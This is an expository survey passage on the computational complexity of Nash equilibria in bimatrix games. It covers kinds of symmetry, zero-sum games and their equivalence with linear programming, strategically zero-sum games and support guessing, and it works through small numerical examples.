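# The complexity of computing Nash equilibria in two-player games, and when symmetry makes it easier

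## Two-player games, equilibrium, and the several meanings of symmetry

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has one, provided the players may randomise, but his proof gives no fast way to find it. No known algorithm is fast on all large games, even with only two players. Results from the mid-2000s give a formal reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists. They show that the two-player problem is complete for a class of search problems called PPAD, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

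The complexity of computing equilibria matters to economists as well as programmers, because economists use equilibria to predict what people and firms will do. Roughgarden (2009) argued in *Computing Equilibria* that when players have limited reasoning ability, an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if someone can compute it with reasonable effort.

Many of the best-known two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choices with the same consequences. Symmetry could make an equilibrium easier to compute, since one strategy can serve for both players, but whether it does depends on the definition of symmetry and on which equilibrium one wants.

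### Strategies, payoffs and best responses

A bimatrix game (A, B) consists of two payoff matrices of the same size. The row player picks a row i and the column player simultaneously picks a column j, and they receive A_ij and B_ij respectively. A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, written x for the row player and y for the column player. Its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. The players draw independently, so the row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum of x_i A_ij y_j over all cells, and the column player's is xᵀBy.

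Suppose the column player plays the mixed strategy y. The i-th entry of the vector Ay is then the average payoff of row i, and a mixture of rows earns the weighted average of these entries. Since an average cannot exceed its largest term, a mixture is optimal exactly when all its probability is on rows with the largest entry, which are the best responses to y. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, stated equilibrium as the condition that each player's support contains only best responses to the other player's strategy. We can check this condition by comparing rows with each other and columns with each other, instead of considering infinitely many alternative mixtures.

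Take A = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and B = [[1, 2], [3, 1]]. Each cell here gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. From top left, the column player moves right, the row player then moves down, the column player moves back left, and the row player moves back up. An equilibrium also can't have only one player mixing, because every pure strategy has a single best reply. So both players mix, and each must be indifferent between the two options. If the column player chooses left with probability q, top earns 1 + 2q and bottom earns 2 − q, which are equal at q = 1/3. If the row player chooses top with probability p, left earns 3 − 2p and right earns 1 + p, which are equal at p = 2/3. The only equilibrium is x = (2/3, 1/3), y = (1/3, 2/3), and it gives each player 5/3. As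 is typical of mixed equilibria, each player's probabilities are determined by the other player's payoffs.

An approximate equilibrium is often good enough. A player's regret is the most that player could gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. For the row player, it is the largest entry of Ay minus xᵀAy. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a pair of strategies is an ε-approximate equilibrium if neither player's regret exceeds ε. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the example and halving the result puts it on that scale. If both players then choose by tossing a fair coin, the better option earns each of them 1/2 and the worse one 1/4, so the coin toss earns 3/8 on average. Each player's regret is therefore 1/8, and the pair of strategies is a 1/8-approximate equilibrium. The definition limits only how much a player could gain by switching, and an approximate equilibrium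 may be far from any exact one, as *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out.

A symmetric game is a bimatrix game with B = Aᵀ, so that the players can swap roles and nothing changes. A symmetric equilibrium is one in which both use the same mixed strategy p. At the pair (p, p) the two players have the same payoff and the same regret, which Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, write as

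Reg(p) = max_i (Ap)_i − pᵀAp.

This number is never negative, because a maximum is at least as large as an average. It is zero exactly when every strategy in the support of p is a best response to p, that is, when (p, p) is a symmetric equilibrium. Finding a symmetric equilibrium therefore means minimizing one function of the single vector p until it reaches zero.

Reg covers only pairs in which both players use the same strategy, so it can miss equilibria, as it does in the game of chicken. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, use the version A = [[0, −1], [1, −10]], where the first strategy is to swerve and the second is to drive straight on. If both players swerve with probability p, the regret in these raw payoffs is (1 − p)(9 − 10p) for p up to 0.9 and p(10p − 9) beyond it. The only zero is at p = 0.9, where each player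 has an expected payoff of −0.1. But the game has two more equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other drives straight on.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Nash's 1951 proof defines a rule for adjusting any pair of mixed strategies. For each pure strategy, the rule calculates how much more that strategy would earn than the player's current mixture, counting the gain as zero if it would earn less. It adds each gain to the probability of that strategy, then divides by the new total so that each player's probabilities sum to 1 again. The rule is continuous and maps the set of all strategy pairs, which is closed, bounded and convex, into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some pair unchanged.

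That pair is an equilibrium. In any mixture, at least one pure strategy in the support earns no more than the average, so its gain is zero and nothing is added to its probability. If the total were above 1, dividing by it would shrink that probability, and the pair would move. So the total is exactly 1, every gain is zero, and neither player can improve.

The rule is a poor algorithm. If both players start by tossing fair coins in the example above, with the original payoffs, top earns 2 against an average of 1.75, a gain of 1/4, and left does the same for the column player. The rule then changes both strategies to (0.6, 0.4). This moves the row player towards the equilibrium value of 2/3 for top, but moves the column player away from the equilibrium value of 1/3 for left.

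A small addition to the argument shows that every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium. If both players of (A, Aᵀ) start from the same strategy p, they compute the same gains and move to the same new strategy, so the rule maps symmetric pairs to symmetric pairs. These pairs form a convex set, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point within it.

In *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson (1963) showed that symmetric two-player games still have symmetric equilibria when payoffs and probabilities are restricted to any ordered field. The rational numbers are such a field, so a symmetric two-player game with rational payoffs always has a symmetric equilibrium whose probabilities can be written exactly as fractions. With three players, rational payoffs don't guarantee an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Nash's paper contains a small three-man poker game whose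 only equilibrium includes the irrational betting probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308.

### Fast algorithms, NP, and problems that always have a solution

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and k such that, on every input of length n, it stops after at most c·nᵏ elementary steps. For a bimatrix game, the input is the list of payoffs. Exhaustive search usually does not run in polynomial time, because a player with n pure strategies has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. To show how quickly such numbers grow, Roughgarden's 2009 survey compares 100n² with n!; at n = 25, 100n² is 62,500 and n! is above 10²⁵. Better hardware barely helps, because when the running time is 2ⁿ, a computer twice as fast can handle an input just one unit longer.

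NP is the class of search problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium is in NP, since checking a proposed equilibrium takes two matrix multiplications and some comparisons.

Complexity theorists compare problems by reductions. A reduction from problem P to problem Q consists of two fast translations. The first turns any instance of P into an instance of Q, and the second turns a solution of the Q instance back into a solution of P. A fast algorithm for Q then gives a fast algorithm for P. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists do not believe such an algorithm exists.

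Roughgarden proves a theorem of Gilboa and Zemel by a reduction from the problem of finding a k-clique in a graph, which is NP-complete. A k-clique is a set of k vertices that are all joined to one another. Given a graph and a number k, the reduction constructs a game in which each player chooses a vertex and whether to be nice or mean. Two nice players get 1 each if their vertices are neighbours, 1 + 1/(2k) each if they chose the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. A mean player who chooses the same vertex as a nice opponent wins k, and the opponent loses k. In all other outcomes, both players get 0.

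If the graph has a k-clique, both players can be nice and randomize uniformly over its vertices, which gives each a payoff of 1 + 1/(2k²). A player who turned mean would get at most 1. Roughgarden also proves the converse: in every equilibrium that gives both players this much, they play uniformly on a k-clique. The threat of a mean opponent stops the players from crowding onto fewer than k vertices. So the task "find an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of at least r, or report that there is none" is NP-complete. The players in this game can swap roles, so the task is NP-complete even for symmetric games.

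Other conditions on the equilibrium have the same effect. A symmetric game always has a symmetric equilibrium, but Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod (2014), in *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether it also has one in which the players use different strategies is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) shows that a range of such yes-or-no questions remain hard for symmetric games even when every payoff is 0 or 1.

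All these tasks allow for the answer "there is none". Without the extra condition, that answer never occurs. Nimrod Megiddo used this fact to argue that finding any equilibrium cannot be NP-complete unless NP = coNP. Suppose the clique problem could be reduced to finding an equilibrium. The reduction would translate a graph with no k-clique into a game. By Nash's theorem the game has an equilibrium, and the reduction would have to translate it back into the answer "no clique". That equilibrium would then be a short proof that the graph has no k-clique, which anyone could check in polynomial time by rerunning the two translations. Every NP problem would have such short proofs for its unsolvable instances, which is what NP = coNP means. Complexity theorists reject NP = coNP about as firmly as they reject P = NP.

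Total search problems are search problems in NP that always have a solution, such as factoring whole numbers into primes. To measure their difficulty, theorists sort them by the argument that guarantees a solution. For PPAD, the argument is that a directed path with a known start must have another end. For the smaller class CLS, it is that gradient descent must stop somewhere.

### What people mean by a symmetric game

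The condition B = Aᵀ goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book and is one of several definitions of symmetry in use. Ham (2013) surveyed a family of them in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, focusing mostly on whether a game is fair. Five properties matter for computing equilibria, and people use the word "symmetric" for all of them.

| What is symmetric | Condition | 2×2 example |
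|---|---|---|
| The players are interchangeable | B = Aᵀ | Chicken: A = [[0, −1], [1, −10]], B = [[0, 1], [−1, −10]] |
| Each payoff matrix equals its own transpose | A = Aᵀ and B = Bᵀ | A = [[3, 1], [1, 2]], B = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| The players are interchangeable and always earn the same | B = A = Aᵀ | A = B = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] |
| The players are interchangeable and one's gain is the other's loss | A = −Aᵀ, B = −A | A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], B = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] |
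| Some relabelling of the actions leaves all payoffs unchanged | depends on the relabelling | Matching Pennies: A = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], B = [[−1, 1], [1, −1]] |

Most of the confusion comes from the term "symmetric matrix", which in linear algebra means a matrix that equals its own transpose. This has little to do with whether the players are interchangeable. The matrix [[3, 1], [1, 2]], for example, appears twice in the table and is also the row player's matrix in the running example. When B is the identity matrix, the result is what Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, call an imitation game, in which the column player earns 1 for copying the row player's choice and nothing otherwise. Both matrices are symmetric, but the players have different interests. If A = Aᵀ and the players are also interchangeable, then B = Aᵀ = A, and the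 game is a common-payoff game.

The running example has no symmetry, even though A equals its transpose, the equilibrium pays both players 5/3, and y is x in reverse order. A relabelling that swapped the players would have to exchange the cells with payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both cells are in the left column, so "left" would have to become both "top" and "bottom", which is impossible. A relabelling that didn't swap the players would have to leave every strategy in place, because the four cells hold four different pairs of payoffs.

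Nash's own definition of a symmetry allows actions to be relabelled. A symmetry is any permutation of the pure strategies that keeps each player's strategies together and preserves the payoffs, whether or not it also exchanges the players. In Matching Pennies, the row player wins if the two choices agree and the column player wins if they differ, so B is not Aᵀ. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the game still has the symmetry up → left → down → right → up, which exchanges the players and flips one player's actions.

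A second theorem in Nash's 1951 paper covers this general case: every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries at once, giving equal probability to any two actions if some symmetry maps one to the other. Sometimes this is enough to find an equilibrium without any calculation. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs do not change if rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors becomes rock for both players. The only strategy that respects this rotation is to play each action with probability 1/3, so that must be an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2018) notes in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that it is the only one. Its expected payoff is 0. Rock-paper-scissors is also a symmetric zero-sum game, with A = −Aᵀ. A 2×2 game of that type is too small to be interesting, as in the table's example, where the first strategy does better than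 the second whatever the opponent does.

Whether symmetry makes an equilibrium easier to find varies across the rows of the table. Within a row, it can also depend on whether the equilibrium must be symmetric.

### Kinds of evidence

An algorithm with a proven polynomial running time shows that the games it covers can be solved efficiently. Much of the other evidence is weaker than it may look. If one method takes exponentially many steps on a family of games, another might still solve them quickly. A completeness proof shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would give fast algorithms for every other problem in its class, but not whether such an algorithm exists. Some lower bounds go further and give a specific running time that no algorithm can beat, provided an unproved assumption holds. Experiments show only how programs behave on the games tested, which are often random. Roughgarden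 warned against reading too much into them because the usual ways of drawing a game at random have zero probability of producing the structure that makes many well-studied classes interesting.

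## Zero-sum games and their equivalence with linear programming

In a zero-sum game B = −A, so the column player loses whatever the row player wins. The matrix A therefore describes the whole game, with the row player trying to make xᵀAy large and the column player trying to make it small. We can find an equilibrium by solving a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms do this in time polynomial in the number of digits in the data. Conversely, any method for solving zero-sum games can solve every linear program, although a complete proof took about sixty years.

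### The linear program and its dual

Suppose the row player must announce x before the column player chooses. The column player will pick a column where xᵀA has its smallest entry, so that entry is the payoff that x guarantees. The best guarantee is the solution of

maximise v subject to (xᵀA)_j ≥ v for every column j, x₁ + … + x_m = 1 and x ≥ 0.

The smallest entry of xᵀA is not a linear function of x, so the linear program adds an unknown v that can be no larger than any entry. Maximizing v makes it equal to the smallest entry.

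To see how high v can go, take any mixed strategy y, multiply the constraint for column j by y_j, and add up the results. This gives v ≤ xᵀAy. Since xᵀAy is also an average of the row payoffs (Ay)_i, it is at most the largest of them. Every y therefore gives an upper bound on v, and the lowest of these bounds is the solution of the dual program,

minimise u subject to (Ay)_i ≤ u for every row i, y₁ + … + y_n = 1 and y ≥ 0.

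This is the problem of a column player who must announce y first and wants to minimize the row player's payoff from a best reply.

We now have v ≤ xᵀAy ≤ u for all choices that satisfy the constraints, which is the weak duality theorem. The strong duality theorem says that the best v equals the best u. For a game, this is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928:

max_x min_j (xᵀA)_j = min_y max_i (Ay)_i.

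The common number is the value of the game. A player who has to announce a mixed strategy first loses nothing by it.

If the row player's payoff matrix is A = [[3, −1], [−2, 1]] and the row player chooses the top row with probability p, the left column gives the row player 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 and the right column gives 1 − 2p. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 3/7, where both are 1/7. If the column player chooses left with probability q, the top row gives the row player 4q − 1 and the bottom row gives 1 − 3q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 2/7, where both are 1/7. So x = (3/7, 4/7), y = (2/7, 5/7), and the value is 1/7. Anyone can check this without repeating the calculation, because x guarantees the row player at least 1/7 and y guarantees that the row player gets no more.

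A pair of optimal strategies is an equilibrium, since neither player can improve on the value while the other plays optimally. Conversely, in an equilibrium, xᵀAy is both the largest entry of Ay and the smallest entry of xᵀA, so x and y give the two programs the same objective value and must both be optimal. Therefore all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoffs, and any optimal x forms an equilibrium with any optimal y. In chicken, which is not zero-sum, each driver goes straight in some equilibrium, but both going straight is not an equilibrium, because either driver would rather swerve than crash.

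*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) describes a shorter form of the two programs. Adding a constant to every payoff shifts the value by that constant and does not change the optimal strategies, so we can make all entries of A positive. Dividing the column player's constraints by u then turns the dual program into "maximise y₁ + … + y_n subject to Ay ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0", where the y_j no longer have to sum to 1. In the example, adding 3 gives [[6, 2], [1, 4]], and the solution is y = (2/22, 5/22). The reciprocal of its sum, 22/7, is the value of the shifted game, and subtracting 3 gives the original value, 1/7.

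The minimax theorem also has a direct proof that doesn't use linear programming, which will matter for the converse. Von Stengel's favourite is an induction on the number of rows and columns that Loomis published in 1946. Let A be the matrix of payoffs to the row player. Let v be the highest expected payoff the row player can guarantee, using strategy x, and let u be the lowest upper bound the column player can impose on that payoff, using strategy y. Then v ≤ u. If every row has expected payoff exactly u against y and every column gives exactly v against x, then xᵀAy equals both numbers, so u = v. Otherwise, suppose some row k has expected payoff less than u against y, and delete it. By induction, the smaller game has a value w, and w ≤ v because the row player has lost an option. If w were less than u, the column player could shift y slightly towards an optimal strategy of the smaller game.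 This would bring the remaining rows below u, and a small enough shift would keep row k below u too. That contradicts the definition of u, so w = u, and since w ≤ v ≤ u, v = u as well. If instead some column gives more than v against x, the same argument works with the players exchanged.

### Why the zero sum matters

The equilibria of every bimatrix game, zero-sum or not, are the solutions of a single optimisation problem. Mangasarian and Stone (1964), in *Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Games and Quadratic Programming*, showed that they are exactly the pairs of mixed strategies x and y that solve

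maximise xᵀ(A + B)y − u − v subject to (Ay)_i ≤ u for every row i and (xᵀB)_j ≤ v for every column j.

We can write the objective as −(u − xᵀAy) − (v − xᵀBy). The constraints make u at least the row player's best payoff against y, so u − xᵀAy is at least the row player's regret. Likewise, v − xᵀBy is at least the column player's regret. So the objective is never positive, and it can reach zero exactly when neither player has any regret. Since every game has an equilibrium, the maximum is zero.

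The constraints are linear, and the only part of the objective that is not linear is xᵀ(A + B)y, which multiplies the unknowns x_i by the unknowns y_j. In a zero-sum game A + B = 0 and this term disappears. What remains is to minimise u + v. One set of constraints involves only y and u, and the other only x and v, so the problem splits into the two linear programs above. (The number v now bounds the column player's payoff, so −v is the row player's guarantee.)

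Chicken shows why keeping the term can be a problem. The objective is zero at both equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives straight on. At the midpoint between these equilibria, both drivers toss a fair coin, each has a regret of 2 in the raw payoffs, and the objective is −4. In a linear program, all points between two optimal points are also optimal, so no linear program in x and y can have exactly the equilibria of chicken as its solutions. Polynomial-time algorithms still exist when A + B has rank one.

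In a symmetric zero-sum game, one strategy is enough. In the formula Reg(p) = max_i (Ap)_i − pᵀAp, the number pᵀAp equals its own transpose, pᵀAᵀp, and if A = −Aᵀ this is −pᵀAp. A number that equals its own negative is zero. So Reg(p) is simply the largest entry of Ap, and (p, p) is an equilibrium exactly when

Ap ≤ 0, p₁ + … + p_n = 1 and p ≥ 0.

For rock-paper-scissors, the three inequalities in Ap ≤ 0 mean that scissors is no more likely than paper, rock no more likely than scissors, and paper no more likely than rock. All three probabilities must therefore be equal, so the equilibrium is unique.

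The zero-sum property removes the quadratic term here, and symmetry between the players is not enough to do so. In the symmetric game A = B = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], both players win 1 if they choose the same action. If both choose the first action with probability p, the regret is max(p, 1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)². This is zero at p = 0, p = 1/2 and p = 1, but 1/8 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. An algorithm that minimizes regret therefore faces several separate minima, and larger games can have many local minima where the regret is positive. Matching Pennies does not satisfy B = Aᵀ, but the two linear programs solve it because it is zero-sum.

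The zero-sum property also makes it easy to find an equilibrium that respects a game's symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues proved that convex optimisation can find, in polynomial time, an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game that respects all its symmetries, without first computing the symmetries. This is possible because the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities respects every symmetry. Only one equilibrium has the smallest sum, because the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set. A symmetry maps equilibria to equilibria without changing the sum of squares, so it must map this one to itself.

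### From linear programs back to games

In October 1947 George Dantzig, who was developing linear programming, explained his ideas to von Neumann. Von Neumann responded with what Dantzig later called an "eye-popping" lecture on duality, which von Neumann conjectured to be equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Dantzig published a construction in 1951 that turns linear programs into games.

Let A now be the constraint matrix of any linear program, "maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0". Its dual is "minimise bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0". Weak duality holds as before, because cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ bᵀy whenever x and y satisfy the constraints. Dantzig's game has the payoff matrix

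D = [[0, A, −b], [−Aᵀ, 0, c], [bᵀ, −cᵀ, 0]].

Each player has one strategy for every constraint, one for every variable, and one more. Since D = −Dᵀ, this is a symmetric zero-sum game, and it has an equilibrium strategy p with Dp ≤ 0. Split p into (y, x, t), where t is the probability of the last strategy. The condition Dp ≤ 0 then consists of three parts:

- Ax ≤ bt
- Aᵀy ≥ ct
- bᵀy ≤ cᵀx

If t is positive, we can divide everything by t. The first two parts then show that x/t satisfies the constraints of the linear program and y/t satisfies those of its dual. The third part shows that the dual objective is no larger than the original one. It is also no smaller, by weak duality, so the two objectives are equal and both solutions are optimal.

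The smallest interesting case is "maximise 3x subject to 2x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 0", whose solution is x = 2. Here D = [[0, 2, −4], [−2, 0, 3], [4, −3, 0]]. This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, in which the first strategy beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The only equilibrium strategy is (1/3, 4/9, 2/9). Dividing the first two probabilities by the third gives y = (1/3)/(2/9) = 3/2 and x = (4/9)/(2/9) = 2, and the primal and dual objectives are both 6.

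If t = 0, the equilibrium still shows that the linear program has no optimal solution whenever bᵀy < cᵀx, because then either cᵀx > 0 or bᵀy < 0. If cᵀx > 0, adding multiples of x to any feasible solution would raise the objective without limit, so the dual has no feasible solution. If bᵀy < 0, the same argument applied to the dual shows that the original program has no feasible solution.

The gap is the remaining case, in which t = 0 and bᵀy = cᵀx. Von Stengel gives the example "maximise x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0", where x has two components, x₁ and x₂. The variable x₁ appears in neither the objective nor the constraint x₂ ≤ 1, so its row and column in D contain only zeros. If both players choose that strategy with certainty, they are in an equilibrium with t = 0, which gives no information about the program. Playing each of the other three strategies with probability 1/3 is also an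 equilibrium strategy and gives the correct answer x₂ = 1, but an algorithm need not return it. Changing the program slightly to avoid the zero row and column doesn't work either, because the objective εx₁ + x₂ has no maximum for any positive ε, however small.

Dantzig himself pointed out the gap. Later textbook proofs of strong duality from the minimax theorem filled it by using Farkas' lemma (1902) to show that some equilibrium always has either t > 0 or bᵀy < cᵀx. The lemma states that if no x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ b, then some y ≥ 0 has yᵀA ≥ 0 and yᵀb < 0. But Farkas' lemma proves strong duality directly, without games, so Adler (2010), in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games*, called the usual argument in a sense a tautology. The argument was also flawed as a reduction, because knowing that an equilibrium with one of these two properties exists does not help an algorithm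 that has found an equilibrium with neither.

Adler gave two repairs. He starts from the problem of finding x ≥ 0 with Ax = b, to which every linear program reduces. If the corresponding game's solution does not settle this problem, it still contains a nonzero vector z ≥ 0 with Az = 0. Adding multiples of z to any solution x would give arbitrarily large solutions. Adler's first method rules this out by requiring the entries of x to sum to at most some large number β. If the problem has a solution, it has one that uses only linearly independent columns of A, and Cramer's rule limits the size of such a solution. For m equations with integer entries no larger than θ, β = m(√m·θ)^m + 1 is large enough. With ten equations and entries up to 10, β is 10¹⁶ + 1, which has only 17 digits. Solving a single symmetric zero-sum game then settles the problem.

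Adler's second method needs no such bound, but it solves up to n games in sequence for a problem with n variables. Whenever solving a game gives a vector z instead of an answer, the variables that are positive in z no longer need to be nonnegative, because adding a large multiple of z at the end makes them nonnegative. Gaussian elimination can then remove these variables from the problem. The method works even for real numbers that have no finite description. Adler concluded that if a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for zero-sum games with real payoffs, one also exists for linear programs with real data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the matrix, not on how many digits its entries have.

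In Dantzig's inequalities, b and c are multiplied by t, so they vanish when t = 0. *A Canonical Game – 75 Years in the Making* (Brooks and Reny, 2023) avoids this by changing the game. It multiplies A by a large number α and adds the vector (c, −b, 0) to every column of the payoff matrix. Since the column player's probabilities sum to 1, b and c always enter the inequalities unscaled. If the value of the game is zero, multiplying an optimal strategy of the column player by α gives optimal solutions of both programs. If the value is positive, any optimal strategy of the row player proves that at least one of the programs has no feasible solution.

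Von Stengel fixes this by adding one row to Dantzig's matrix. The row has a 1 in every column except the last, where it has −M for some large M. In the example with x₁ and x₂, M = 3 is large enough. If the column player chooses the useless strategy for x₁, the row player can now reply with the new row and win 1, which eliminates the uninformative equilibrium. Against the informative strategy, the new row earns 2/3 − 3/3 = −1/3, so that strategy remains optimal. In general, if the game's value is zero, t must be positive, and a positive value again gives a proof that one of the programs is infeasible. M appears in only one entry, while in Brooks and Reny's game a large number multiplies all of A. However, the extra row makes the game asymmetric.

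The gap never occurs for linear programs that come from games. In the short form with positive payoffs, all entries of b and c are 1. If t were 0, Ax ≤ 0 would force x to be zero, bᵀy ≤ cᵀx would then force y to be zero, and the probabilities could not sum to 1. Dantzig's construction therefore turns any zero-sum game with m rows and n columns into a symmetric one with m + n + 1 strategies per player. A polynomial-time method for symmetric zero-sum games would thus also solve all zero-sum games in polynomial time, so symmetry does not make zero-sum games substantially easier to solve.

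### Games that are zero-sum in disguise

Some games have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game even though their payoffs do not sum to zero, because many changes to the payoffs do not affect anyone's best responses. Suppose we add 5 to every entry in one column of A. The row player then gets 5 more whenever the column player picks that column, whichever row they play, so every comparison between rows stays the same. Best responses also stay the same if we add a constant to every entry in a row of B, or multiply either matrix by a positive number. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, prove that these changes preserve the set of equilibria, having found the fact stated elsewhere but not proved. The additions also leave every regret unchanged, and the multiplications only rescale it.

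The simplest case is a strictly competitive game, in which any change from one pair of mixed strategies to another either leaves both payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that such games are zero-sum after a suitable choice of payoff scales, but other authors treated them as a wider class. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) found no proof in the literature and supplied two. If A_ij and B_ij are the two players' payoffs in each cell, a game is strictly competitive exactly when B_ij = μ − λA_ij in every cell, for some number μ and some positive λ. Equivalently, the points (A_ij, B_ij) all lie on one downward-sloping line or all coincide.

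One of their proofs compares the row player's gains with the column player's losses, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. Strict competition forces the two matrices to have their 0s and 1s in the same cells. Suppose the matrices differ, and pick a cell where the difference is largest. By mixing, the players can move gradually from a cell with 0 to a cell with 1, so at some point the row player's expected gain equals the gain in the chosen cell. The column player's expected loss must then also equal the loss in that cell, since otherwise only one player would care which of the two outcomes occurred. So the average difference over the mixture equals the largest difference in any cell. This is impossible because the mixture includes a cell where the difference is zero, so the two matrices must be equal.

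The condition that the players have opposite preferences has to cover mixed strategies. Suppose one row contains cells with payoffs (0, 3) and (2, 0), and another cell has payoffs (1, 1). The players have opposite preferences over these three cells. But if the column player tosses a coin to choose between the first two, the expected payoffs are (1, 1.5), which the column player prefers to (1, 1) while the row player is indifferent. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the theorem to any convex sets of strategies, as long as each player's payoff is linear in each strategy separately. One of its proofs needs only the finite theorem for games with three actions per player, because any three pairs of strategies span a game of that size.

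Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically Zero-Sum Games*, studied a larger class, which contains every game that the harmless changes can turn into a zero-sum game. The changes can do this exactly when some positive number γ makes every entry of B + γA equal to r_i + s_j, a number for the row plus a number for the column. In that case, subtracting s_j/γ from each column of A and r_i from each row of B gives B = −γA, and dividing B by γ makes the game zero-sum.

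The running example with A = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and B = [[1, 2], [3, 1]] passes this test. With γ = 1, the sum A + B is [[4, 3], [4, 3]], which depends only on the column. Subtracting 4 and 3 from the columns of A gives [[−1, −2], [−3, −1]], which is −B. The linear program for this matrix gives x = (2/3, 1/3) and y = (1/3, 2/3), the equilibrium we found earlier from the indifference conditions. The game is not strictly competitive, since the column player prefers the payoffs (1, 3) to (1, 2) while the row player is indifferent between them.

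We can find γ by choosing two rows and two columns and calculating top left minus top right minus bottom left plus bottom right, once in A and once in B. This combination is zero for every matrix of the form r_i + s_j, so the result for B must be −γ times the result for A. In the example the results are 3 and −3, so γ = 1. Larger games have many such choices, and the same γ must work for all of them. Heyman and Gupta's algorithm does the whole test and finds the equivalent zero-sum game in time proportional to the number of cells, mn. Using Moulin and Vial's original characterisation directly takes time of order m³n³.

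The test has a simple meaning in the Mangasarian–Stone program. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by γ, the program's bilinear term becomes xᵀ(γA + B)y. When γA + B has entries r_i + s_j, this term equals the average of the r_i under x plus the average of the s_j under y, which is linear. Heyman and Gupta report that Kontogiannis and Spirakis found that a suitable γ makes the program concave exactly when the game is strategically zero-sum. So although a quadratic program with a concave objective is also easy to solve, allowing such objectives does not extend the method to any more games.

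For a symmetric game, γ can always be taken as 1, because exchanging the players turns a valid γ into 1/γ. The test then becomes

a_ij + a_ji = a_ii + a_jj for every pair of strategies i and j.

If a_ij + a_ji = a_ii + a_jj for all i and j, subtracting a_jj from each column j of A gives a symmetric zero-sum game with the same equilibria. One form of the prisoner's dilemma satisfies this condition. Suppose each player can give up c to give the other b, with b greater than c. Two cooperators get b − c each, two defectors get 0, and when only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −c and the defector gets b. Both sides of the equation then equal b − c. The equivalent zero-sum game is [[0, −c], [c, 0]], where defecting is better whatever the other player does. Both players can therefore gain by cooperating in a strategically zero-sum game, which is impossible in a strictly competitive game.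 Chicken does not satisfy the condition, because its off-diagonal payoffs, −1 and 1, sum to 0, while its diagonal payoffs, 0 and −10, sum to −10.

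## Search over supports and the Lemke–Howson algorithm

Linear programming is still useful for games like chicken that are not equivalent to zero-sum games. Once we know each player's support, which is the set of strategies they use with positive probability, a linear program finds the probabilities. But there are exponentially many possible supports.

### Guessing the supports

Suppose we guess that the row player uses only rows in a set I, that the column player uses only columns in a set J, and that all these rows and columns are best responses. Then x and y must satisfy

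- (Ay)_i = u for every row i in I, and (Ay)_i ≤ u for every other row
- (xᵀB)_j = v for every column j in J, and (xᵀB)_j ≤ v for every other column
- x_i = 0 outside I and y_j = 0 outside J, with x and y nonnegative and each summing to 1

All of these conditions are linear. The guess fixes which rows and columns must give the maximum payoff, so the product xᵀ(A + B)y from the Mangasarian–Stone program is not needed. Solving a linear program therefore either finds an equilibrium that fits the guess or proves that none does.

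The inequalities are needed because rows can have equal payoffs without being best responses. An example is the 3×2 game in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) with A = [[3, 3], [2, 5], [0, 6]] and B = [[3, 2], [2, 4], [3, 0]]. The row player is indifferent between the first and third rows only if the column player plays each column with probability 1/2. Those rows then have an expected payoff of 3, but the second row has 3.5.

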